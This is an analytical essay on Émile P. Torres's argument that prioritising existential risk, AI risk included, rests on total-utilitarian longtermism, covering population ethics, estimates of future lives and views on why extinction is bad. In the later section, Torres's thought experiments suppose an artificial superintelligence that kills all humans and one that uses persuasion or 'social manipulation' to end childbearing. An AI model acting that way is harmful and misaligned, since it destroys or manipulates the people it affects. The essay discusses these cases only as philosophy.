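# Émile P. Torres's case that AI safety rests on total-utilitarian longtermism

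## Torres's writings and the ideas they criticise

Émile P. Torres (born 1982) is an American philosopher and historian of ideas who writes about how people came to think human extinction possible and whether it would be bad. Torres belonged for about a decade to the circles that made preventing extinction a cause, and since 2021 has been one of the sharpest critics of those circles. Torres's central charge is that many philanthropists and researchers give priority to "existential risk", including the risk from advanced artificial intelligence, because of an ethics that adds up the welfare of enormous numbers of people who do not exist yet and may never exist.

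Most of the people Torres criticises belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, or to the overlapping rationalist community, which grew up around online writing on reasoning and AI. Many of them work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The claim that AI safety "rests on" a moral theory could mean that concern about AI makes no sense without the theory or, more weakly, that the theory provides the strongest argument for the concern, or that the people who started the field happened to hold it. An essay can establish one of these claims without establishing the others.

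### Ranking populations

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its simplest theory is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Suppose a number can express how well a life goes, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In outcome A, ten people live at welfare 5. In outcome B, twenty people live at welfare 4. The totals are 50 and 80, so the total view ranks B higher, although everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A. It ranks a thousand people at welfare 0.1 higher still, because their total is 100. In general, the total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons*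 (1984) shaped the modern debate, called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Total utilitarianism, which Torres also calls "totalist" or "total impersonalist" utilitarianism, is the view that we should maximise total welfare, including the welfare of people we could bring into existence. The total view only ranks outcomes by total welfare, so a person can accept it without accepting total utilitarianism, for instance by holding that nobody may kill one person in order to create two.

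Person-affecting views reject the ranking. They hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so never being born wrongs nobody. If the ten people in A are also among the twenty in B, each of them has one point less welfare in B. The other ten are not better off in B than in A, because they do not exist in A. On these views, B is therefore worse.

The person-affecting view has a well-known difficulty, which Parfit also described. Suppose a society uses up its natural resources, lives a little better for a while and leaves its descendants much poorer. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations the descendants are people who would never have existed under a policy of conservation. If their lives are worth living, depletion was not worse for any of them, and a strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining what was wrong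 with it. This non-identity problem is one reason the debate has stayed open. Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, a digest of a paper on longtermism, that it remains controversial whether adding lives worth living is good in itself.

Under contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle come from individuals, one at a time, and a contractualist does not add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. People who will never exist are not obviously able to complain at all.

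### Longtermism

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, defines longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend an axiological version, on which far-future effects do most to determine how good our options are, and a deontic version, on which they also do most to determine what we should do. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill think both versions are true even if the far future is taken to start surprisingly late, say a hundred years from now.

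In *Understanding "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) calls longtermism a "quasi-religious worldview" influenced by utilitarian ethics and transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds. In Torres's account, longtermism holds that one of our most important obligations is to make sure that as many digital people as possible come into existence. MacAskill's definition doesn't include digital people or an obligation to increase the population.

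Torres deliberately criticises more than the claim in MacAskill's sentence. In the online discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, a short book from 2021, Torres said the target was "Bostromism", a set of connected moral claims in the work of the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, with total utilitarianism and transhumanism as its two main ingredients. Torres added that leading longtermists had taken a great deal from Bostrom. One participant objected that the views of some longtermists are not longtermism. Another answered that a movement could then escape criticism of its most objectionable belief just by leaving it out of the definition. Both have a point, because Torres's description may well fit what some influential people believed, but someone who accepts only MacAskill's sentence is not committed to the rest of that description.

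### Existential risk, in two versions

Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in *Existential Risks* (2002). The definition, which Bostrom (2009) repeats, covers any disaster that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would greatly and permanently reduce its potential. The second condition depends on what "potential" means. In 2002 Bostrom had in mind the passage from a human to a "posthuman" society, whose members have capacities far beyond those of present humans.

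The 2002 paper's list of disasters shows this. *Existential risk*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, summarises the categories. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, for example through nuclear war or an unfriendly AI. "Crunches" are cases in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential to enhance itself, perhaps because governments or social pressure have ended technological development. A healthy and peaceful humanity that stayed on Earth and never became posthuman could therefore count as an existential disaster, though many people who fear extinction would not call that future a disaster.

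Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, gave the newer definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential risk is one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This wording no longer mentions the posthuman goal, a change that Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, emphasises in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism* (2021). Ord also proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential. On Belfield's reading, a decision never to become posthuman or leave Earth need not count as destroying that potential. Torres, by contrast, takes "potential" to mean posthumans, space colonies and vast computer simulations, whether quoting Ord or Bostrom.

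### How many people the future could hold

Estimates of the future population multiply two guesses, how long humanity or its successors will last and how many lives each century will contain. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* makes this calculation for a humanity that stays on Earth, then for one that settles the Solar System, the Milky Way, or as much of the universe as physics allows. It then allows for digital persons, morally relevant successors of humanity who exist in digital rather than biological form.

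In a 1983 article on nuclear war for *Foreign Affairs*, the astronomer Carl Sagan gave an early and modest estimate of the number of people still to come. He assumed that humanity would last about ten million years, a typical span for a successful species, with a steady population and lifespans of about a century. That makes 100,000 generations of roughly five billion people, or 500 trillion future people, all of them biological and living on Earth.

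Greaves and MacAskill reach a number of similar size by a different calculation. According to the Global Priorities Institute, they assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which gives 10¹⁷ lives, and multiplying by 0.1% gives an expected 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. This figure already accounts for the likelihood that humanity dies out early, whereas Sagan's is the number of people who would live if humanity did last.

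In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, an essay for the magazine *Current Affairs*, Torres also cites two much larger estimates by Greaves and MacAskill. They estimate 10¹⁸ lives if humanity stays on Earth but some of its successors are digital, and about 10⁴⁵ if digital people fill the Milky Way. The second figure also depends on this civilisation lasting for an immense stretch of time.

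The largest number in the dispute comes from Bostrom's *How big is the cosmic endowment*, which starts from the stars that fast, self-copying probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. If one star in ten has a planet that people could make habitable, and each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, the total is about 10³⁵ human lives. Artificial habitats in space would add many orders of magnitude. If civilisation instead used the stars' energy to run human-like minds on computers, the total would be at least 10⁵⁸.

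The estimates of future lives range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁵⁸, and almost all of that gap comes from assumptions about engineering and about the mind. If simulated people feel nothing, the digital lives drop out of the total. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. That is roughly right on the total view, since even Sagan's figure is tens of thousands of times the present population. On a strict person-affecting view, the number has no bearing on how bad extinction would be, because people who never exist have lost nothing.

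### From supporter to critic

Torres, who published as Phil Torres until about 2021, identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist before becoming a critic of these movements. Torres's books from that earlier period include *The End* (2016), on religious and secular ideas of the apocalypse, and *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), an introductory textbook on existential risk. The textbook surveyed the threats and added a category Torres called "agential risk", which concerns the people and groups who might cause a catastrophe.

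The break became public with the 2021 mini-book *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"? The Case Against Longtermism*. The title quotes Bostrom, who had written that even the worst wars, plagues and earthquakes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argued that this view could help to excuse atrocities if powerful people took it literally. The break was not yet complete, since the mini-book ends, according to a critic commenting under Belfield's response, with the hope that it will help "rehabilitate" longtermism.

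The *Current Affairs* essay followed in July 2021 and took the case to general readers. Torres opens by asking why Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of research on existential risk, could say that climate change is not an existential risk without a runaway scenario, and attributes this to longtermist arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill had calculated that with 10¹⁴ lives to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres illustrates this with two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes the future population very slightly more likely to exist, and says that on the longtermist view we would have to toss a coin to choose between them. Torres still supports concern for future generations, writing that people matter equally whenever they live, and advises: "Care about the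 long term, I like to say, but don't be a longtermist."

In October 2021 the online magazine *Aeon* published *Against Longtermism*, the fullest of Torres's popular essays. In it, Torres claims that longtermism combines transhumanism and the ambition to colonise space with a morality close to total utilitarianism, and that putting humanity's "potential" above everything else endangers people alive now. Torres adds that the advanced technology needed to fulfil this potential is also the main source of extinction risk.

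The *Salon* essay of 20 August 2022, *Understanding "longtermism"*, appeared in the same month as MacAskill's book. Torres claims that longtermism took shape in a narrow and wealthy community, that its transhumanism descends from eugenics, and that it is gaining influence over governments and billionaires. The essay's attention to longtermism's proponents and intellectual ancestry is new, with Bostrom's interest in selecting embryos for intelligence as a leading example. Torres also notes that MacAskill now calls the far future "a" key priority where it had earlier been "the" key priority, and doubts that the change helps much. Such evidence bears on where the ideas came from, but it cannot settle whether they are true or whether someone worried about AI has to hold them.

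Torres was worried about AI too. Eleven days after the *Salon* essay, the *Washington Post* published an opinion piece by Torres under the headline "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind".

Torres began a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in 2020. The thesis became *Human Extinction*, a 542-page book that Routledge published in July 2023 with a copyright date of 2024. Its first part is a history of the idea of extinction since the Presocratic philosophers. The second part, on "existential ethics", is about whether it would be right or wrong to bring about our extinction, and distinguishes the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing. In April 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published the paper that set out "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven movements, including longtermism, which they regard as one bundle. Torres published two papers on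 the ethics of extinction in 2025, one in the philosophy journal *Synthese* and one in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*. In the second, Torres describes a scenario in which artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, wipes out humanity, and examines how people with different views of extinction would judge it.

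## Does the priority of existential risk depend on total utilitarianism?

In the essays of 2021, Torres argues that longtermists can rank existential risk above all other problems only with the help of a theory close to total utilitarianism. Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. Longtermists put existential risk first because of the future that humanity would lose, and only in small part because of the people who would die.
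2. That lost future, humanity's "potential", means posthumans, the settlement of space and as many good lives as possible, and this goal comes from a theory of value close to total utilitarianism.
3. Without such a theory, people who are never born lose nothing, so their absence does not make a catastrophe worse.

If all three are true, anyone who rejects total utilitarianism must also give up the claim that existential risk is far more important than any other problem. They could still dread extinction, because it would kill everyone alive.

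### Bostrom's calculation

The best evidence that lost potential drives the ranking comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom repeats Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he saw a much larger one between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom agrees that existential catastrophes matter mainly because "they would destroy the future".

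Bostrom then puts a number on that future. Suppose the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, the same millionth of a percentage point as in Greaves and MacAskill's example. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

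These figures imply Bostrom's conclusion that the project is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. A second calculation in the paper, which Torres also quotes, contains an error. Bostrom takes 10⁵² future lives, all of them simulated, gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right and lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom reports a hundred billion times a billion, which is only 10²⁰. The error understates Bostrom's case and doesn't affect the dispute.

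The moral assumptions matter more than the arithmetic, and Bostrom states them openly. He assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. Together these assumptions amount to the total view, though he does not call it that. He describes them as a simplified version of one important class of theories, does not argue for them, and later says the whole calculation is made from the perspective of utilitarianism. Torres reads the paper correctly on this point.

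The total view alone does not produce the number, however. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ also requires assuming that humanity, once it avoids the catastrophe, will survive the full billion years. Thorstad's blog series on how such estimates become inflated, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, begins with this problem of cumulative risk, the total chance of catastrophe over humanity's whole future. If every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect about a hundred more centuries instead of ten million. At a billion lives per century, that is 10¹¹ future lives, so lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth about a thousand lives instead of a hundred million.

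Bostrom gives reasons to expect the risk to fall. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone once humanity had self-sustaining colonies elsewhere, and a technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous inventions left to make and better foresight. But these reasons depend on a future in space, which the cautious figure of 10¹⁶ leaves out. A total utilitarian who expected humanity to stay on a permanently dangerous Earth might find better uses for money than reducing existential risk.

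### What counts as "potential"

Torres's critics have objected to how the essays quote Bostrom. In *Current Affairs*, Torres cites Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but omits the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, replied that Bostrom was working out what one theory implies and is not even a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results). The objection is fair as far as Bostrom's own beliefs go, but the omitted words support Torres's larger case because they tie the ranking to utilitarians. Torres answered, much as in the earlier exchange about "Bostromism", that the target was the view set out in the papers, whoever holds it.

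Torres makes a similar omission in charging that Bostrom would have us abandon the poor. Torres quotes Bostrom's warning not to "fritter" altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In the 2013 paper, the warning accompanies a rule Bostrom calls maxipok, under which we should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom describes maxipok as at best a rule of thumb for when we act "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and says there are clearly other moral ends. So Bostrom ranks the uses of impersonal charity but doesn't settle how much of our lives it should govern. For a philanthropist choosing between malaria nets and AI research, though, the ranking is as stark as Torres says.

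The dispute over the word "potential" is harder to settle. Longtermists who replied to Torres said that it means the people who could live in the future and their freedom to decide what to do with that future. On this reading, the dangers are extinction and "lock-in", a state that later generations cannot undo, such as a worldwide dictatorship with perfect surveillance. Belfield's *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism* supports this reading by pointing out that proponents of Ord's Long Reflection want humanity to postpone transhumanist enhancement and large-scale settlement of space until the reflection is over.

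In answer, Torres imagined people who give up dangerous technology and live happily in small green communities for as long as the Earth lasts. Torres says that this too would count as an existential catastrophe, and by Bostrom's definitions it would. Bostrom's 2002 list already implied this. The 2013 paper calls such an outcome "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, and it makes no exception for people who stop by choice. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, but that does little to explain why anyone should give priority to preventing this one. Ord's definition, as Belfield reads it, leaves room for such a choice, so Torres's second premise fits Bostrom better than it fits Ord.

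Another reply accuses Torres of mistaking one form of technological utopianism for longtermism itself. Its author imagines someone who cares only that the world contains exactly one jar of Marmite. This person could agree that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long run, since a million years with one jar would be better than a week with one. The example is deliberately silly, but its logic is sound. Longtermism requires something of value that accumulates as the future gets longer, but this could be beauty or knowledge as easily as welfare, and it need not involve posthumans or space colonies.

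Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, warns against taking too much comfort from such broad formulations. MacAskill's definition sounds modest, even trite, but Bramble calls the proposal radical because of what longtermists mean by the "longterm". The Marmite example also supports this warning, because it removes welfare from the argument but keeps the adding up over immense periods that lets the far future outweigh everything else.

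### People who are never born

Torres grants that people can reach longtermism by other routes but considers total utilitarianism "by far the most compelling" theory for reaching it. Torres quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who told an effective altruism conference that the simplest argument for the long-term future is available to a hedonistic total utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain. Torres says that for a contractualist who follows Scanlon, lives that never begin don't matter, so longtermism has little basis.

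Defenders have offered several grounds for prioritizing existential risk that do not involve counting future people. Belfield credits Ord with showing how longtermism fits conservatism, obligations to the past and virtue ethics. Stefan Riedener has examined existential risk through the Christian ethics of Thomas Aquinas. Bostrom had already listed alternatives in 2013, including Robert Adams's idea that we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. Bostrom also suggests that most living people, after reasonable deliberation, would probably want their governments to reduce the risk, and that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.

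These are real reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but they do not obviously make avoiding one the top priority. A duty to our ancestors is one duty among many, and it is equally strong whether the future would have held 10¹⁴ lives or 10⁵⁸. Bostrom concedes that the priority of reducing existential risk "may vary substantially among different moral theories".

Greaves and MacAskill say that strong longtermism is "at least fairly robust" to changes in the theory of value, though they leave some variations for later research. Someone who doesn't count it as a loss when possible people are never born can still value improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. For example, if a large population will live in the year 3000 whatever we do, it is still worth lowering the chance that a permanent tyranny will rule it. The argument does require a "wide" person-affecting view, which lets us compare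 how well off people are in two futures even when the futures contain different people. A strict person-affecting view runs into the non-identity problem, since our intervention would change who is born. Even on the wide view, the argument supports only the priority of preventing tyrannies and other bad futures with people in them. Preventing extinction becomes a lower priority, except for the harm to people alive when it happens.

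Moral uncertainty can also lead someone who isn't a total utilitarian to rank existential risk first. Suppose they think the total view has only a 1% chance of being true, and they weight the stakes under each theory by the probability that the theory is right. Bostrom's hundred million lives then still count as a million. But this ranking still depends on the stakes under the total view, and on the contested assumption that we can measure the stakes of rival moral theories on a single scale.

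Torres argues against counting the unborn by comparing two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will explode in exactly a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in exactly a thousand years. Torres stipulates that both groups would have added the same amount of welfare to the world. If only total welfare matters, there is no moral difference between the two acts. Torres thinks many theories would, under extreme and unrealistic conditions, permit torturing Joey to stop him, but that torturing Suzy would be out of the question.

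Most readers will probably agree that Joey does something far worse. But the comparison doesn't separate how bad an outcome is from how wrong an act is. Someone who accepts the total view can think the two outcomes equally bad and still condemn Joey more harshly, because he violates his victims' rights and Suzy violates nobody's.

The judgement that Joey's outcome is worse also does not make Suzy's harmless. Suppose a life that never begins counts for one-thousandth as much as a life cut short. Bostrom's hundred million lives would then count as a hundred thousand, which is still a large benefit from reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. To overturn the ranking, Torres needs to show that the unborn count for nothing or almost nothing, and the intuition about Joey and Suzy does not show that.

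The ranking therefore does not strictly need total utilitarianism, or even the total view. On critical-level theories, for example, the value a life adds is the amount by which its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 2, a life at welfare 5 adds 3. This lowers the value of a future of such lives by 40%, which hardly matters when there are 10¹⁶ of them. But prioritizing the prevention of extinction does seem to require some view on which extra good lives, or extra amounts of something else, keep adding value. The total view is the simplest of these and gives the largest numbers, so Torres has a good case that it is the strongest support.

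One participant in the online debate over Torres's essays, who defended the critique as fair, said that most longtermists rely on such a view in practice. The most popular defences this person knew of appealed to the value of the lives that extinction would prevent, whether or not the defender added them up as the total view does. People who worry mainly about the deaths in an extinction share the longtermists' priority, but not for longtermist reasons. The participant could think of two longtermist defences that don't appeal to the value of those future lives. Our descendants might rescue suffering beings elsewhere in the cosmos, or they might take the place of populations that would be worse off. It is not obvious that preventing extinction is the best way to achieve either. This is one person's impression, but it fits the papers by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill, in which future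 lives are central.

### Tiny probabilities and present harm

Torres thinks the link to utilitarianism is dangerous as well as doubtful. In the *Current Affairs* essay, Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill as writing that when we evaluate actions, we can often begin by ignoring their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, which are little more than "tie-breakers". Torres warns of atrocities in the mini-book because, on this reasoning, a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future could outweigh almost any present harm.

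The most extreme example comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. He imagines the head of the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. A president who had taken Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. This would seem justified on Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives, since a millionth of that is ten billion, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. Häggström generally supports longtermism, but he offered the case to warn politicians against taking the argument literally.

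Some longtermists answer that the president has overlooked that a nuclear attack on Germany could start a world war. If the attack raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, it would fail by the president's own standard. That is surely right about the real world, but it would not satisfy Torres, who holds that a theory has gone wrong if it forbids an atrocity only because of what the facts happen to be.

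Torres applies the same test to a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead finds it plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. In the discussion of Belfield's response, several participants pointed out that other things are not equal, because saving a life in a rich country costs vastly more. Torres thinks a theory that favours the rich even in principle has a serious problem.

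Belfield calls the Germany case a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and adds that longtermism does not have to rest on utilitarianism. This is the better answer, because Bostrom's calculation and the total view itself only rank outcomes, which is compatible with a rule against killing the innocent. Only someone who also believes that we must always produce the best expected outcome has to agree with the president. The charge of licensing atrocity is therefore an objection to total utilitarianism as a theory of right action, which the ranking does not require.

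Other replies appeal to moral uncertainty as a reason for restraint. A person who gives real weight to theories that forbid killing the innocent will hesitate to do it because a single theory favors it. But if we multiply each theory's stakes by its probability, as in the argument for ranking existential risk first, the theory with the largest stakes can again determine the choice. Moral uncertainty restrains the president only if we account for it in some other way, for instance by ruling out acts that several plausible theories condemn.

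Philosophers call the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one "fanaticism". Longtermists have written about it as a problem for their own views, and Bostrom was among the first of them to warn against simply following expected value. Torres thinks the problem is worse than they admit. Some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the end of our universe into another one. If there is any chance of that, the expected number of future people may be infinite, and every action with some chance of helping them has infinite expected value. We can then no longer use expected value to choose among those actions.

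Belfield would rather not argue from tiny probabilities. Ord puts the existential risk this century at about one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce it by 1 to 10%. A commenter who had put Torres's mini-book on a course syllabus objected that no donor can buy an arms control regime, though $50 million might raise the chance of one by 1 to 5%. The trade-off between small reductions in risk and lives saved today seemed "part of the deal" to the commenter. Multiplying the two ranges gives an expected reduction of between 0.01% and 0.5%. Those are guesses, but even the lowest is ten thousand times the reduction in Bostrom's example.

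## Why human extinction would be bad: three answers in Torres's later work

Torres's popular essays attack one reason for dreading extinction, the loss of an immense future population. In the second part of *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres sorts the other reasons philosophers have given, including reasons for welcoming extinction, into three groups. Torres refined the scheme in a 2025 paper for *Synthese* and then applied it to AI. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres imagines an ASI that develops a physics humans cannot understand, kills everyone on Earth within a week and harvests the atoms in their bodies. Torres is sceptical that this will happen but asks exactly why it would be bad.

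### Dying out and no longer existing

Torres bases the scheme on a distinction between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, and Being Extinct, the state of no longer existing. Torres compares them to dying and being dead. Some people fear only the pain of dying, while others would dread being dead even if dying were painless.

Almost everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The disagreement is about what Being Extinct adds:

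- On equivalence views, it adds nothing. Extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad.
- On further-loss views, humanity's no longer existing is a bad in addition to the suffering and deaths of dying out.
- On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, even if the process of dying out were terrible.

Torres draws these views on a graph, with the number of deaths in a catastrophe on the horizontal axis and its badness on the vertical axis. The line climbs steadily as more people die. Once deaths reach 100% of humanity, an equivalence theorist draws the line level, since nobody remains who could suffer from humanity's absence. A further-loss theorist draws a jump upward, because the last death also ends everything that would have followed. A pro-extinctionist draws a fall, because human misery is over or because humans can no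 longer harm the rest of nature.

Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone shows how much depends on that last point. In a population of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. On an equivalence view, the difference between peace and the first war is therefore 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. But if the survivors would have had Sagan's 500 trillion descendants, and each missing life counts as much as a death, the difference between the two wars is about 63,000 times as large as the difference between peace and the first war.

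Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, cites a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which found that most people see a larger difference between peace and the war with survivors than between that war and extinction. The article's abstract lists as a key concept the idea that catastrophes causing extinction are different in kind from others. In the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025), Torres attributes this idea to further-loss theorists and disagrees with it, seeing no discontinuity between the deaths of 99% and 100% of people. Torres concludes that we should not strongly prioritise preventing extinction over fighting global poverty, climate change or factory farming.

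### Childlessness, massacre and sterility

The three families disagree most clearly when nobody dies early. Torres imagines an ASI that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, using the philosopher David Benatar's argument that being born is always a net harm. People freely stop having children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. Equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in this. One of them, Jan Narveson, concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Torres also places Scanlon's contractualism, a view about right and wrong, among the equivalence views. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observed that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive at the time.

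Further-loss theorists would consider the same peaceful ending a tragedy. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Most pro-extinctionists would consider such an ending very good.

Two details complicate the equivalence theorists' verdict. Torres gives the ASI a superpower of "social manipulation", and people manipulated into childlessness have not freely chosen it. Torres therefore requires that the ASI persuade them with "genuinely good philosophical arguments". Even voluntary extinction would also be bad on an equivalence view if the last generation suffered enough. Benatar thinks their lives might be so miserable that creating some more people, so that extinction happens gradually, could be justified.

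Nearly all sides agree that Going Extinct would be terrible if the ASI killed everyone violently. Even Benatar rejects "killing-extinction" and accepts only "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children. The sides disagree about the main reason. Equivalence theorists consider it the worst possible catastrophe because it has the most victims. Longtermists think the deaths are the smaller part of the loss. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage once wrote that the worst thing about extinction "is that there would be no future generations", though Torres notes that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since.

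An ASI might also kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists would then disagree about whether death harms the person who dies. Those who follow Epicurus think it does not, so they would apparently have to conclude that nothing bad had happened.

A longtermist responding to Torres's 2021 essays proposed a case between the peaceful and the violent ending, in which everyone on Earth discovers that they are sterile. People who wanted children would grieve. The writer thought the outcome would be bad beyond this grief, because nobody would be left to laugh at a joke, listen to music or enjoy the beauty of nature.

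Torres's scheme suggests that an equivalence theorist can count both the grief and the special suffering of people who know they are the last. Torres calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". People facing extinction couldn't comfort each other, as people do in ordinary disasters, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would become despondent in that situation and detached from much of what gives our lives value. But once the last person has died, there is nobody left for humanity's absence to harm.

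Sterility is a poor test of whether there is a further loss, because the grief is so prominent. To remove the grief, we would have to suppose that nobody wanted children anyway and that the last people lived contentedly, which is nearly the case of voluntary childlessness again. Readers who still feel that something terrible has happened have a reason to reject the equivalence view, and many probably will.

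### Further losses without total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is perhaps the most obvious further-loss view, but Torres describes several others that do not depend on adding up welfare. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for their actions, so the moral universe would disappear with us. He concluded that we have a duty not to destroy the future possibility of such life. Ord similarly argues from "cosmic significance" that if we are alone in the universe, our extinction would remove the only beings who will ever choose based on right and wrong.

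Other philosophers point out that extinction would leave projects unfinished, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe. Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last, and that singing, friendship and jokes would disappear with us. Günther Anders, who wrote about the threat of nuclear annihilation, feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember that they had lived.

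So by Torres's own classification, a person can think that an ASI would destroy something in addition to eight billion lives without being a total utilitarian. Torres says that longtermists themselves give some of these reasons, appealing to cosmic significance and the value of art and science as well as to future welfare.

These views give weaker support to the very high priority longtermists assign to existential risk. Torres points out that a moderate loss might make the line in the graph jump by a few inches, while a loss as great as Parfit had in mind might make it jump by thousands of feet or even miles. It is hard to see how an unfinished theory of physics could raise it by miles. Jonas's duty may be very strict, but like a duty to our ancestors, it does not grow with the number of future people.

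In an interview with Caddy, *Is There a Best Way to Think About the Future of Earth?*, Torres suggested that perhaps we should cherish, preserve and care for valuable things rather than just maximise them. Someone who takes this attitude to humanity has a reason to protect it but no reason to want ten times as many people.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against views that give humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, many further-loss theorists will have to rely on welfare instead, which would bring them closer to the theory Torres criticises.

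Even then, extinction is a loss on the total view only if future lives would be good on balance. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp considers whether we should deflect an asteroid that would cause our extinction, given that a quadrillion people could live in the future. He thinks it is not obvious that we should, because those lives would contain so much suffering. A total utilitarian who expected suffering to outweigh happiness would be a pro-extinctionist.

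### Torres's own position

Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", yet calls extinction in a catastrophe inflicted by ASI "unimaginably terrible" and supports measures to prevent such catastrophes, because everyone alive would suffer and die. Torres thinks we fail to grasp that harm because our feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, and recommends breaking large numbers into smaller ones, for example by writing out a million deaths as ten lots of 100,000 (eight billion would take 80,000 lots).

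This position is good evidence against the strongest reading of Torres's thesis, that concern about AI logically requires total utilitarianism. Torres rejects total utilitarianism and still has a powerful reason to want to stop an ASI from killing everyone. However, Torres gives up the further claim that preventing extinction matters vastly more than preventing a catastrophe with survivors.

The qualifications come from sympathy with the other two families. Torres denies being a pro-extinctionist but is "somewhat sympathetic" to three arguments for that view: that life is inherently not worth living, that the world happens to be full of misery, and that humans are destroying the biosphere. Torres tentatively accepts the claim about misery and believes suffering counts for more than happiness. Torres also sympathizes with some further-loss views, including one called "humanism". According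 to the publisher's description of the book on AbeBooks, Torres thinks dying out would be very bad in most cases, but that the outcome could still be good overall.

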